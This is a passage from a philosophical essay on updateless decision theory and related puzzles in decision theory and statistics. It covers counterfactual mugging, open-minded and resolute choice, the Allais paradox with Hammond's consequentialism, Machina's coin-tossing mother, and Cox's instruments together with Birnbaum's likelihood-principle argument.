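The rule's advantage is that she no longer has to justify choosing one period of her ignorance over another. But it specifies only which facts to leave out of the prior, not what probability to put in their place. Setting aside the result of a fair coin toss leaves a chance of one half, but after setting aside the parity of the 10,000th digit, she still has to decide how probable it is that the digit is odd.

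It may also be impossible to set aside knowledge of the digit. *Doubts about Updatelessness* considers a logical inductor, a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it calculates. A powerful one can calculate the digit in a great many ways. To make it believe the digit is different, Omega would have to falsify each of these calculations, then everything connected with them, and eventually all of mathematics.

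If Omega falsified only the calculations that are easy to find, it could treat two reasoners differently even though they would do the same things in the real world. Suppose the digit is one on which Omega pays out, and both reasoners know it. In Omega's test, one still reaches the true digit by a route that Omega missed. It realises that it is in a test and pays, since paying there costs it nothing in reality. The other reaches the false digit, believes it has lost and refuses, so Omega rewards only the first. The post calls the problem unfair for this reason, and concludes that muggings on mathematical facts have more to do with controlling the predictor's calculation than with caring about impossible worlds. On that view, they provide no new reason to care about ruled-out worlds of any kind.

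### Possibilities that nobody had considered

A prior can also be defective because it omits a possibility. *Open-minded updatelessness* is about agents who commit to a policy and later think of a possibility they had never considered. A *closed-minded* agent ignores the new possibility and keeps its policy. An *open-minded* agent works out what prior it should have had if it had thought of everything it can think of now, and switches to the policy with the best average under that prior. It is still updateless because it does not condition on what it has seen.

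The post's example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or keep going. Alice's opponent moves first, but he predicts perfectly how she will respond. Suppose she scores 1 if only he swerves, −1 if only she does and −10 if they crash. She plans to keep going whatever he does, expecting him to foresee this and swerve, but he keeps going. It occurs to her for the first time that he may be a "crazy" driver, who never swerves whatever he predicts.

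An updateful Alice will swerve, since −1 is better than −10. A closed-minded Alice will crash. An open-minded Alice asks what probability c she should have given to crazy drivers at the start. A policy of always keeping going averages

$$(1-c)\times 1+c\times(-10)=1-11c.$$

A policy of swerving when he keeps going scores −1 against both kinds of driver, because a normal driver will foresee it and keep going too. She should therefore swerve if c is more than 2/11.

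Suppose c is 1/4. Swerving averages −1 and keeping going averages −1.75, so she swerves. A normal driver can exploit this by keeping going, which makes her think of crazy drivers and swerve. She then scores −1 against him, when her original plan would have scored 1. She can prevent this only by keeping going, which has the worse average. The post uses such a case to show that an agent whose awareness can grow cannot in general have both the best ex-ante average and immunity to this kind of exploitation. With these payoffs, though, keeping going achieves both if c is below 2/11.

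The post recommends the rule with the best average, which seems right here. Being exploitable means losing to one kind of opponent, and Alice doesn't know which kind she has met when she decides. She has not ruled out either driver, so even if she cares only about the actual world, she has reason to count both.

A commenter replied that open-minded agents will encourage others to behave crazily in order to get into the agents' priors, which restarts the race to commit first. One of the post's writers answered that if Alice had known about crazy drivers from the start, she would have wanted to swerve anyway, so she is no worse off than a better-informed person. This answer is good if c is the right probability, but the theory does not supply c, because it takes a method for setting priors as given. The post mentions giving all the possibilities equal probability, or favouring simpler ones.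 It also discusses a popular rule that keeps the ratios between one's old probabilities the same when a new possibility appears. Critics reply that the new possibility may be evidence about the old ones.

The gap matters more for a digit of pi. If a woman first thinks about the 10,000th digit when Omega tells her what it is, she would have to work out what probability she should have given that value beforehand. When this came up in the discussion, the same writer agreed that nobody knows how to assign such probabilities, but considered this a problem for every decision theory that relies on a prior about mathematics.

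### The same tails every week

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) argues that ordinary learning should also be able to change the prior. Omega tosses a coin once, it lands tails, and the woman pays Omega $100. The next week Omega returns and asks for another $100 because of the same toss, and it plans to come back every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000 in each week for which it predicted she would pay on tails.

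An updateless chooser whose prior probability of heads is one half pays every time, because the average payoff is the same at every visit. After two years she has paid $10,400. Demski suspects that many people who would happily pay at first will feel foolish by the hundredth week, and that those who don't may feel uneasy if Omega uses a digit of pi instead.

He also has an argument that doesn't rely on this feeling. An agent can't learn what sort of world it lives in unless it starts with a broad prior, and a broad prior will include some very strange worlds. In one, which he calls Lizard World, lizards reward anyone whose policy is to choose updatefully on Earth. Suppose the woman's prior gave Lizard World a probability of 1 in 1,000, and its lizards pay $10 million to people who would refuse Omega. Refusing then averages $10,000, and paying averages just under $4,950. She will therefore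 refuse Omega because of lizards she has known all her adult life don't exist. No-mega caused the same problem for payers, but she might at least have met No-mega instead of Omega. If her prior never changes, worlds she ruled out long ago can still affect her choices, so the claim that updateless choosers pay Omega assumes that her prior contains no such worlds.

Demski therefore considers a requirement he calls Eventual Learning. At time t, an agent chooses updatelessly using the beliefs it held at some time f(t), where f(t) grows without limit, so any given fact eventually enters the prior. If the woman's prior lags a year behind her knowledge, she pays Omega 52 times, or $5,200, and then stops, because her prior now includes the result of the toss. She also stops obeying the lizards. If Omega tosses a new coin every week, however, she keeps paying, because the latest result is always too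 recent to be in her prior.

Demski does not claim that Eventual Learning is a true requirement of rationality, and it does not specify whether the lag should be a day or a decade. An imaginary critic in his post objects that an updateless chooser gives up money in her own branch only when she has a good reason, so Eventual Learning requires her to ignore good reasons once they get old. Demski replies that a reason that comes from the prior is good only if the prior is good.

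To show that people don't already have the right prior, Demski imagines designers who know exactly what humans value and must choose a prior for a superintelligent AI. The critic would give the AI humanity's own prior, but nobody knows exactly what that is. Suppose the designers have narrowed it down to two candidates, and an AI that used a compromise between the two would cause a catastrophe. The designers would want the AI to find out which candidate is correct and use that one. He thinks people are in a similar position, since they are still working out which prior they endorse.

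This is a good reason not to freeze the first prior one happens to have. It doesn't establish which prior is correct, and Demski accepts that he needs some standard for priors besides accuracy. The digit of pi shows why, since the most accurate prior gives an even digit a probability of 1, and a woman with that prior refuses to pay.

He tentatively suggests that a coin is fair if it belongs naturally to a sequence of tosses that come out about half and half, with no further pattern that he is clever enough to exploit. Distant digits of pi pass this test only for a person who can't calculate them. A commenter on the post similarly suggests that the woman might stop paying on the day she would have found out the digit if Omega had never appeared. Both ideas make the right answer depend on how good she is at arithmetic, so someone slow at it should pay Omega in some cases where someone faster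 should not.

Demski also suggests treating the policy as the result of bargaining between the possible outcomes. Suppose Omega will make five visits and the woman starts with $500 whichever way the coin lands. She chooses the number of payments that maximizes the product of her final wealth on heads and her final wealth on tails. Two payments leave her with $20,500 on heads and $300 on tails, a product of 6.15 million. Three payments give 6.1 million, and five give zero, because they leave her with nothing on tails. She therefore pays twice and then stops. Demski calls this a toy analysis and admits that Nesov's game gives the tails side no motive to bargain.

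### Committing early and learning more

Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on updateless reasoning about mathematics, argued in 2024 that a trade-off remains however one adjusts the prior. If the woman lets a digit of pi affect her choices, she does better in situations where she needs to know it, but she can no longer coordinate with the self she would have been had the digit been different. She can't solve this by selecting only the information that is safe to use. If she selects it using everything she knows, she has already updated, and if she selects it beforehand, she has to trust a prior she formed before she had thought much.

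Yudkowsky replied that he didn't recognise updatelessness in descriptions of an agent that refuses to learn or is terrified of information. An updateless agent learns, he said, by responding to new information in the way its past self would have wanted. This is right, though incomplete. The woman can use the digit to open a combination lock and still pay Omega, because using it for locks and ignoring it for Omega is a good policy.

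Soto agreed, and said he had always understood updatelessness this way. He worries about how the agent tells the locks from the Omegas. Its prior must determine in advance which acts should depend on which information, and different priors will determine this differently. Two updateless agents may therefore each commit to demands that the other will reject, even though each is following the best policy by its own prior. Soto shares the intuition in favour of the best average, so he and Yudkowsky disagree less about updateless choice than about how compatible the priors of very intelligent agents will be.

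One commenter suggested updating on calculations but not on observations. The woman would then pay when Omega uses a coin and refuse when it uses a digit of pi. This proposal comes closest to identifying a privileged prior, one that includes all of mathematics and no news about the world. Soto answered that the two kinds of information are not sharply distinct, and that even if they were, other agents might not respect the distinction. Nesov's story supports the first point, because the woman learns a mathematical fact by observing Omega state it.

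### Procedures that endorse themselves

In the discussion of Soto's argument, Dai used the name "self-endorsement" for the property Yudkowsky thinks refusers lack. An agent has it if it would keep its way of deciding even when free to rewrite it. *Understanding Trust* gives conditions under which an agent has this property. The simplest result is about an agent that chooses a whole policy at once by its ex-ante average. It assumes that payoffs depend only on the agent's outward behaviour, not on how it reaches its decisions. Any policy in which the agent rewrites itself can then be matched by one with the same outward behaviour and no rewriting. The two have the same average, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

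Demski and his co-authors find this unsatisfying, because a single calculation settles everything and no earlier self has to trust a later one. They turn to Dai's original version of updateless choice, which picks the best response to each observation separately. Such an agent can get stuck with a worse outcome. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It wins $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red this time, although pressing green twice would win more.

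Showing that this kind of agent also endorses itself requires assuming that it never gets caught in such traps. Under a more elaborate theorem, the agent can trust its later choices without knowing what they will be. But the theorem allows each rewrite to change only one response, and it requires the agent to know how valuable its best choices will be before it knows what they are. The paper compares this last requirement to knowing how good one's next chess move will be without having found the move. It describes all these results as sketches.

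The proofs also don't cover the difficulty that pi raises, because they concern agents who are uncertain about the world but have no trouble with calculation. An agent that is still working out its mathematics may begin with almost any beliefs, and the paper calls such a prior "terrible". The paper's goal is for the agent to behave as though it had updated whenever that is to its advantage, but it doesn't yet have a way to define an observation for an agent whose beliefs change because it has thought for longer.

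Even if they succeed, self-endorsement will not determine which prior to use. Each theorem calculates every average with one set of probabilities, and it holds whatever those probabilities are. An agent whose prior gives each parity a probability of one half will pay Omega, an agent whose prior already includes the digit will refuse, and neither will want to change. Yudkowsky's complaint about theories that their own followers would abandon therefore does not apply to someone who looked up the 10,000th digit of pi before becoming updateless.

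## A mother's coin toss and the risks one has already run

Omega, the driver and the demon all forecast the chooser's behaviour, so what she did in one world could affect her payoff in another. Economists have found a similar conflict between plans and later choices in cases where nobody predicts anything. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, describes a mother who has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either child outright. She tosses the coin and her daughter wins. Her son reminds her that she prefers tossing to giving his sister the treat outright, and asks for another toss.

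If the mother's preferences haven't changed, it seems she should agree. But the loser of the second toss could say the same thing, so she would go on tossing and nobody would ever eat the treat. Machina answers that the boy has had his chance. For a person with preferences like the mother's, a risk she has already borne can affect what she wants next. The boy could have won, and that is part of the mother's reason for now giving the treat to his sister.

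An average over who ends up with the treat cannot represent this preference. Suppose the outcome is worth 1 whichever child gets the treat. The toss then has an average value of ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1, the same as giving the treat to either child outright, yet she prefers the toss. The economist Peter Diamond used a similar choice in 1967 to criticise John Harsanyi's utilitarianism, on which the toss and the two outright gifts are equally good. The mother may also have a reason to decline free information, despite Good's theorem. If she learns how the coin landed before she has assigned heads to one child and tails to the other, she can no longer use that toss to choose fairly between them.

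### Why not toss again?

Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, propose that a chance of getting something is itself a good, and that a 50% chance is more than half as valuable as a certainty. For example, if a chance of p is worth √p to a child, giving two children a 50% chance each is worth about 1.41 in total, while giving one child a certainty and the other no chance is worth 1.

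The mother can use this to answer her son. A second toss would raise his overall chance to three quarters, since he had a half chance of winning the first toss and would get half of the remaining half. It would lower his sister's chance to a quarter. On the same scale, these chances are worth about 1.37, so the second toss would make things less fair.

But the figure of three quarters includes the world in which the boy won the first toss, and it assumes that his sister would not have got a second toss if she had lost. If the mother would have given either loser exactly one more toss, each child would have had a half chance overall, and the second toss would only make the first one pointless. The calculation therefore depends on what the mother would have done had the coin landed the other way, and her son may ask why that matters now. Bradley and Stefánsson mention another explanation, which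 they think is compatible with their own. After the toss the treat belongs to the girl, so her brother no longer has a claim to it. That explanation depends only on the actual toss and the terms on which the mother made it.

Keeping to the result can also mean doing less good. In a version with three children, the mother can give the whole treat to the eldest or toss a coin to decide which of the younger two gets a slightly smaller treat. She prefers to toss because this spreads the chances more evenly. Once the coin has landed, though, she could do a little more good by giving the whole treat to the eldest. If she foresees that she will do this, she has no reason to toss. Bradley and Stefánsson find this conclusion too pessimistic, since people settle things fairly by tossing coins all the time. They say that the younger two benefited from having an even chance, and that the mother would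 destroy this benefit if she ignored the result.

It is hard to see how the mother could destroy something that is already past, but a weaker claim is enough. If she was always going to give the treat to the eldest, the younger two never had a real chance. Whether she has treated them fairly depends on what she does after the toss, which is a fact about the actual world.

### The Allais choices as a tree

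The preferences that Allais described concern money, not fairness. We can present the choices as a two-stage game. With probability 0.89, a draw ends the game and gives the woman a fixed prize. Otherwise, she chooses between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million and a 1 in 11 chance of nothing. The table shows what each plan offers before the draw.

| Fixed prize on the 0.89 branch | Plan to take the million | Plan to gamble | Plan most people prefer |
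|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1 million for certain | 10% chance of $5 million, 89% chance of $1 million, 1% chance of nothing | Take the million |
| Nothing | 11% chance of $1 million, 89% chance of nothing | 10% chance of $5 million, 90% chance of nothing | Gamble |

People who maximise expected utility cannot have both preferences. The fixed prize adds the same amount to both plans in a row, so it cancels out. In either row, taking the million is the better plan only if

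$$0.11\,u(\$1\text{m})>0.10\,u(\$5\text{m})+0.01\,u(\$0).$$

Once the woman reaches the choice, she has ruled out the worlds in which she gets the fixed prize. The two versions of the game differ only in that prize, so they are identical from then on. But if she follows the plan that most people prefer, she will take the million in one version and gamble in the other.

The 2026 forum essay *On The Independence Axiom* defends the usual pattern. If the fixed prize is $1 million, the woman can guarantee herself a fortune, and it is reasonable to value that. If it is nothing, she will probably end up with nothing anyway, so she may as well try for the larger amount. This is a good reason to prefer different plans before the draw, but a weaker reason to act differently afterwards, because by then she can guarantee herself a million in both versions.

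### Only what can still happen

She should not act differently, according to Peter Hammond's principle. In *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, Hammond (1988) requires people to choose the same way in part of a decision tree as they would if that part were the whole tree. He also requires their choices to depend on the available consequences and not on the shape of the tree. Economists call this consequentialism, but it is not the ethical theory of that name. He proves that people who meet these requirements must obey the *independence axiom*, which states that anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C with the same odds, whatever C is. If their choices are also continuous, they must maximise expected utility.

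The Allais game illustrates the argument. When the woman reaches the choice, the same things can still happen in both versions, so she must choose the same act in both. If she also carries out her plans, she must have planned that act in both. If she also ranks plans only by the overall probability of each prize, the rankings in the table must match too, but for most people they don't. Lotito credits Howard Raiffa with first showing the conflict in this two-stage form in 1968 (*Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*).

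This principle is close to what the refuser believes when she keeps her $100 from Omega. There it counted against maximising the ex-ante average, but Hammond uses it here to argue for maximising one. The principle can support both conclusions because no predictor links the two branches of the Allais game, so the regrouping from the umbrella case works.

People who reject Hammond's conclusion can lose money by changing their plans. Suppose the fixed prize is nothing, and the woman holds a ticket that will give her the million if she reaches the choice. She prefers the plan to gamble, so she pays a trader $100 to swap the ticket for one that gives her the gamble. If she reaches the choice, she would rather have the certain million, so she pays another $100 to swap back. She ends up $100 poorer if the draw ends the game and $200 poorer if it doesn't. She loses money in every world, so this argument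 against her doesn't depend on an average.

She could avoid the first payment by foreseeing the second. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) accepts that such arguments are unconvincing unless the person knows the whole set-up in advance, but he thinks that some versions work even against people with foresight. One can easily be built here. The woman expects to take the million if she reaches the choice, but for now she would prefer to end up gambling. A trader offers to remove the million from her later options for $100, and she accepts, even though she could have had the same gamble for free by choosing it.

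### Sticking to the plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed a way to avoid both losses in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. A *resolute* chooser picks the plan she likes best at the start and lets that judgement settle what she does later. In the Allais game she gambles as planned, without paying for the second exchange or needing anyone to remove the million. But she has to give up Hammond's principle, because her act depends on a branch she has ruled out.

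Lotito compares the approaches using an example from Hammond (1976). A man would like to take an addictive drug for a while and stop before it harms him, but once he has started he will want to continue. A *myopic* chooser, who considers only what he wants at each moment, becomes an addict. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts this and never starts. A *resolute* chooser starts, and stops when he planned to. The resolute man gets what he most wanted, provided he can really stop.

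Resolute choice is close to updateless choice, since in both a person follows the plan that looked best before she learned anything. But a resolute chooser has to make a plan beforehand, and need not rank the plans by their averages. Resolute choice raises the same question as the hitchhiker's payment, because when the woman reaches the choice, she would rather have the million, and there may be no trader nearby. Gustafsson thinks resoluteness fails as an escape once one spells it out, and anyone who agrees with Hedden that rationality concerns single moments will reject it too.

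Wlodek Rabinowicz tried to reconcile resoluteness with foresight. In *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too* (1995), he describes a "wise" chooser, who can adjust her preferences to fit her plan and can foresee that she will. What she should do later may depend on what she did, or might have done, earlier. She therefore doesn't have to act against her preferences when the time comes. Bradley and Stefánsson regard the mother who keeps to the result of her toss as an example.

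Bradley and Stefánsson don't think the woman in the Allais game can use the same defence. People usually explain her preferences by her wish to avoid risk, or by the regret she would feel if she turned down a certain million and ended up with nothing. But when she reaches the choice, she can avoid both by taking the million, whatever the fixed prize was. Her own reasons therefore favour taking it in both versions. They conclude that she should plan to do so, and should gamble only if she must decide before the draw. She would then be ranking plans by what she will know when she chooses, as well as by the probability of each prize.

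This seems the best account of the Allais preferences. The woman pays neither trader, because she plans now to do what she will want to do later. On this account, the fixed prize also stops mattering once she has ruled it out. In the mother's case, unlike the Allais case, what could have happened still matters after it has failed to happen.

### "The treat after a fair toss"

A supporter of Hammond can deny even that role by describing the outcomes more fully. "The girl has the treat after a fair toss" is one outcome, and "the girl has the treat because her mother picked her" is another. Suppose the first is worth 1.2 and the second 1. Tossing then averages 1.2, so a mother who maximises expected utility will toss. If her daughter wins, she can secure 1.2 by giving her the treat, whereas a second toss would spoil the fairness of the first. All of these outcomes can actually happen, so she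 doesn't have to care about a world in which her son won. Gustafsson's definition allows this, since it counts everything the person cares about as part of the outcome.

This is convincing for the mother, because the toss really happened and her children would notice the difference between winning it and being her favourite. *On The Independence Axiom* objects that if we can answer every apparent violation this way, by adding whatever influenced the choice to the description of the outcome, then no behaviour could ever count against the axiom.

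If we may describe outcomes however we like, the principle that only actual outcomes matter rules out nothing. In counterfactual mugging, for example, a woman who pays Omega could say that she values "being $100 poorer after a real chance of $10,000" more than "keeping $100 after having no chance". Both describe the actual world, because Omega would have foreseen a refusal and given a refuser nothing on heads. With outcomes described this way, even MacAskill's Guaranteed Payoffs implies that she should pay.

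We can limit the descriptions by asking whether the person cares about the added feature in other situations. The mother would presumably object if a teacher favoured one pupil, and she will accept a slightly smaller treat for the sake of fairness. Regret passes this test too, but to avoid it the woman in the Allais game should take the million in both versions, so it doesn't justify her gambling after the draw. Paying Omega is harder to justify this way. Few people who learned that a friend had secretly entered them in a draw for $10,000 last year, and that they had lost, would think that having had the chance was worth $100 to them.

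The principle therefore still has some content, but we can't tell from a single set of choices whether a person has violated it. We also need to know what she cares about.

Redescription also creates a problem for Hammond's side. His proof depends on comparing the same options in different trees. If every outcome includes the history that led to it, options with different histories are never the same, so the requirement to choose alike rarely applies. Bradley and Stefánsson say that the mother then satisfies consequentialism formally, but perhaps not in spirit. Fuller descriptions make the independence axiom easier to obey, but they also reduce the support that Hammond's argument gives it.

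### Why an average?

Someone who gives up the independence axiom can still rank policies, but she needn't rank them by their averages. The economist John Quiggin proposed a more general rule in 1982, which the philosopher Lara Buchak defends as a rational way to treat risk. For a policy with two possible results, it gives the score

$$\text{worse result}+r(p)\times(\text{better result}-\text{worse result}),$$

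where p is the probability of the better result. If r(p) = p, the score is the ordinary average. A cautious person might use r(p) = p², which gives less weight to the chance of doing better.

In Nesov's game, the cautious person scores paying at −$100 + ¼ × $10,100, or $2,425, so she pays. If the prize were only $250, paying would still average $75, but she would score it at −$12.50 and refuse. Someone who judges policies only by their worst result never pays Omega. All of these people choose whole policies and still count the heads outcome as they did before the toss. They are updateless in the broad sense that they don't discard ruled-out worlds, but only one of them goes by the average. Demski's bargain between heads and tails, which multiplies the two results, is also updateless in this sense but doesn't use the average.

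A common argument for choosing by the average appeals to the long run. Stuart Armstrong argued in 2009 that a person who faces many independent gambles of limited size will probably end up with close to the sum of their averages. He concluded that, unless she enjoys risk, she should choose by the average even if she rejects the independence axiom. *On The Independence Axiom* replies that this fails when gains compound. Suppose each toss of a coin either raises a woman's wealth by 50% or cuts it by 40%. Her average gain is 5% a toss, but one win and one loss leave her with 90% of what she had, so if she keeps playing she will almost certainly lose nearly everything.

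This example shows that she shouldn't maximise average *money*. She can avoid ruin by maximising the average logarithm of her wealth, which is still an average. The long-run argument is less help to someone choosing a single policy for her whole life, because she will live in only one of the worlds in her prior and will never receive the average across them.

Garrabrant's objection to utility theory, which inspired Leong's sealed-envelope game, does seem to apply to Hammond. Hammond's argument assumes something close to indifference towards ruled-out worlds, so an updateless agent can't use it. Nesov made a related point in the forum discussion of Garrabrant's remark. Preferences are coherent when several decisions fit together, but an updateless agent makes only one decision, its choice of policy, so there is no other decision for it to fit with. We could ask what the agent would have chosen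 from a smaller set of policies, but it never faces that choice.

This is awkward for people who pay Omega on the grounds that paying yields $4,950 on average. Hammond's principle could explain why they should use an average, but they reject that principle when they count the heads world. They need another argument for averaging, though lacking one doesn't show that averaging is wrong, and Nesov didn't conclude that it was. He thinks that some kind of coherence between decisions belongs in any decision theory, and that expected utility is no more a mistake than updatelessness.

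*On The Independence Axiom* treats updating and the independence axiom as formally the same thing. This can't be right, because a woman who never updates and always follows the policy with the best average obeys the axiom in the umbrella case. Counterfactual mugging doesn't violate the axiom either. It can look like a violation because paying is worse than refusing on tails, yet an even chance of paying or receiving Omega's prize is better than an even chance of refusing or receiving the prize. But the axiom doesn't apply here, because a refuser would not receive the prize, so the common element C differs between the two gambles.

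Benja Fallenstein defended the axiom in 2012 for an agent that chooses a complete plan in advance. Fallenstein argued that if one result of an experiment would make a plan more attractive, and the other would make it no less attractive, the agent should already find the plan more attractive. This argument doesn't require the agent to forget anything later, but it assumes that one can judge the plan separately after each result. The mother denies this unless the outcomes include the fairness of the toss, and Fallenstein's answer to such cases was to include it.

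How an updateless person aggregates results across possible worlds also affects what she does about MacAskill's bomb. With r(p) = p², she treats the one-in-a-trillion-trillion risk of burning to death as if it were about twice as large, and she still takes Left unless she values avoiding that death at an astronomical sum. If she judges policies by their worst result, she pays $100 and takes Right, even though she hasn't updated on the bomb.

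## Two measuring instruments, one of which was not used

Statisticians routinely judge a method by averaging over all the results it could have produced, most of which never occur. In *Some Problems Connected with Statistical Inference*, Cox (1958) used an example to ask how far this averaging should go. A woman measures a quantity with one of two instruments, chosen by a fair coin toss, and she knows which one she used. Suppose both instruments' readings follow a normal distribution centred on the true value, with a standard deviation of 1 for the precise instrument and 10 for the imprecise one.

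She wants to report a *95% confidence interval*, a range that comes from a rule whose ranges contain the true value 95% of the time. This percentage is the rule's *coverage*. She could insist on 95% coverage for each instrument. But the rule will also cover the truth 95% of the time if it does better than that with the precise instrument and worse with the imprecise one. Let a and b be the distances she adds to and subtracts from a precise and an imprecise reading. The rule with the shortest intervals on average minimises (a + b)/2 subject to

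$$\tfrac12\,C(a)+\tfrac12\,C(b/10)=0.95,$$

where C(z) is the probability that a reading falls within z standard deviations of the truth.

| Rule | Precise instrument | Imprecise instrument | Average half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% for each instrument | ±1.96, covers 95% | ±19.6, covers 95% | 10.8 |
| 95% on average | ±2.7, covers 99.4% | ±16.8, covers 90.6% | 9.7 |

The second rule narrows the interval for the imprecise instrument, where added coverage takes more width. Suppose the coin chose that instrument. The woman reports her reading plus or minus 16.8 and calls this a 95% interval, although intervals of that width from the imprecise instrument miss the truth more than 9% of the time. The 95% figure is correct only as an average that includes readings from an instrument she didn't use. An employer's limit on soakings created the same difficulty in the umbrella example.

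The gap can be much wider. *Constructing Ensembles of Pseudo-Experiments* repeats the calculation for 68% intervals, using a particle that decays in one of two ways instead of a coin. The best half-widths are 2.2 and 5.1, and the interval for the imprecise measurement contains the truth only 39% of the time. The coin's odds matter too. If the coin selects the imprecise instrument only one time in ten, the shortest rule with 95% average coverage gives that instrument a half-width of 9.7 and a coverage of 67%. The philosopher Deborah Mayo tells the story as a joke in *66 Years of Cox's (1958) Chestnut* (2024). A woman tosses a coin to choose between a scale that is always right and one that is right half the time. She knows she used the bad one but claims that her method is right 75% of the time.

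### Following a rule and learning from data

Cox presented the example as a test of whether the quantity is zero, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Suppose the test is meant to detect a true value of 10. If the risk is 5% for each instrument, the woman rejects zero when an imprecise reading exceeds 16.4 or a precise one exceeds 1.64. The best test overall moves these limits to about 12.8 and 5.1. The false alarm rate then rises to nearly 10% with the imprecise instrument and falls to almost zero with the precise one. The average chance of detecting that value rises from 63% to 69%.

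Cox accepted this test for someone who only wants a rule with certain long-run properties, though he doubted that it was sensible to want them. He called the test "surely no good" for someone asking what she can learn from the data she has. The fact that she might have used a different instrument seems irrelevant to a reading that she knows came from this one. In a standard textbook, which Mayo (2013) quotes in *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle*, Lehmann and Romano say that the choice between the two calculations depends on the context.

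Cox's advice became known as the *conditionality principle*. Under its weak form, if a random device unrelated to the quantity being measured chose the experiment, and we know which experiment took place, we should draw the same conclusion as if no other experiment had been possible. Most people readily accept this. But the woman's 95% interval still relies on an average over all the readings the imprecise instrument might have given, and she got only one of them.

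### Results that did not occur

*Frequentists* are statisticians who justify a procedure by how often it would err over repeated samples, so they rely on samples that nobody observed, even when only one instrument exists. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys objected to this in *Theory of Probability*, first published in 1939. He criticized the *p-value*, which is the probability, if a hypothesis is true, of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed. A low p-value counts against the hypothesis. Jeffreys complained that one may then reject a true hypothesis because it failed to predict results that did not happen.

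*A note on recent criticisms to Birnbaum's theorem* (Peña and Berger, 2017) discusses a type of case in which this matters. Suppose a woman suspects that a coin favours heads. She tosses it 12 times and gets nine heads and three tails. The p-value for a fair coin is 7.3% if she had planned to toss it exactly 12 times, and 3.3% if she had planned to stop at the third tail. At the usual 5% threshold, she rejects fairness only under the second plan, though she saw the same tosses. The p-values differ because the plans would have produced different results in worlds she has ruled out.

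Let θ be the coin's probability of heads. Her result has probability 220 θ⁹(1 − θ)³ under the fixed plan and 55 θ⁹(1 − θ)³ under the stopping plan. Seen as a function of θ, this probability is called the *likelihood*. The two likelihoods are proportional, so the ratio of the likelihoods at any two values of θ is the same under both plans. According to the *likelihood principle*, results with proportional likelihoods carry the same evidence about the unknown quantity. Anyone who accepts this principle cannot consistently use p-values or coverage as measures of evidence.

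### From the unused instrument to the unobserved sample

In 1962 the statistician Allan Birnbaum argued that anyone who agrees with Cox about the instruments and also accepts the *sufficiency principle* is committed to the likelihood principle. The sufficiency principle says that two results of one experiment carry the same evidence if they differ only in a detail whose probability, given everything else, doesn't depend on the unknown quantity. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) says Birnbaum's theorem is controversial because its premises are weak enough that many frequentists find both plausible.

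For the 12 tosses, suppose a separate fair coin had decided which plan the woman would follow. By the conditionality principle, nine heads and three tails under the fixed plan would mean the same in this larger experiment as when the fixed plan is the only one, and likewise for the stopping plan. In the larger experiment, given nine heads and three tails, the probability that she was following the fixed plan is 220/275, or 80%, whatever the value of θ. She would therefore learn nothing more about θ from knowing which plan she followed, so by the sufficiency principle the two results carry the same evidence. The result thus means the same under either plan, even if nobody tossed the separate coin. The same steps work for any two results with proportional likelihoods.

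If this is right, a frequentist who follows Cox in ignoring the instrument that was not used must also ignore every reading she did not get.

### Mayo's challenge to the proof

Mayo thinks the argument uses one phrase in two senses. She reads Cox's principle as an instruction to calculate from the experiment known to have taken place, not from the mixture. For the woman with the coin, this gives p-values of 7.3% and 3.3%. The step that relies on sufficiency treats the two results as equal within the mixture. A frequentist who calculates from the mixture averages the p-values and gets 5.3% for both. Each calculation is consistent by itself, but one can't apply both to the same data, and the equal averages don't make the separate p-values equal.

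Dawid (2014), in *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"*, replies that Birnbaum's principle is only a claim that the evidence is the same in two situations, not an instruction of this kind. It doesn't specify how to measure that evidence. On this reading, the theorem is sound, and frequentists who dislike its conclusion have to give up a premise. In her *Rejoinder* (2014), Mayo insists that she uses Birnbaum's own definition, which includes the words about ignoring the structure of the mixture.

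Peña and Berger explain the disagreement by separating a method's output from a person's final conclusion. On their reading, Mayo applies conditionality to final conclusions but sufficiency only to a method's outputs. A woman who reports 7.3% under one plan and 3.3% under the other satisfies both requirements, but she draws different conclusions from two results that carry the same evidence by Birnbaum's version of sufficiency. This seems correct. Mayo has described a consistent way to be a frequentist, but it gives up one of Birnbaum's premises as he meant it.

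Evans, in *What does the proof of Birnbaum's theorem prove?* (2013), says the theorem needs a further hypothesis, because the two principles directly connect only some pairs of results and the proof has to link those connections into a chain. Peña and Berger answer that if the evidence is equal at each link, it is equal at the ends of the chain. Lincovil Curivil and Patriota, in *Birnbaum's principles in Venn diagrams* (2026), have since checked a version of the theorem for finite experiments with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. They find that the conditionality principle is enough by itself when extended from mixtures of experiments to every random feature of the data that is unrelated to the unknown quantity. They leave open whether a frequentist should describe conditioning as preserving *equal* evidence at all.

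She has a reason not to. Cox recommended replacing the averaged report with the conditional one because he thought the conditional one was better. If conditioning improves a report, the replacement goes in one direction only, and there is no equality to pass along the chain. Lincovil Curivil and Patriota mention earlier statisticians who favoured this one-way reading. Birnbaum later blamed his own two-way version for what he called "the monster of the likelihood axiom".

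### Reasons to care about samples one did not get

Within a few years, Birnbaum had rejected the likelihood principle. According to Mayo's *Rejoinder*, he objected that it allows interpretations very likely to be seriously misleading. He wanted a concept of evidence under which a method rarely yields strong evidence against a true hypothesis and often yields it against a false one.

The standard example is a researcher who keeps measuring a quantity until the average of her readings is 1.96 standard errors away from zero. Even if the true value is zero, she is certain to reach that point eventually. If she stops after 169 readings, then under the likelihood principle her evidence is the same as that of a colleague who had planned 169 readings and got the same average. Cox thought this refuted the principle. On this view, the samples she did not get are relevant because they show how easily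 her method would have misled her.

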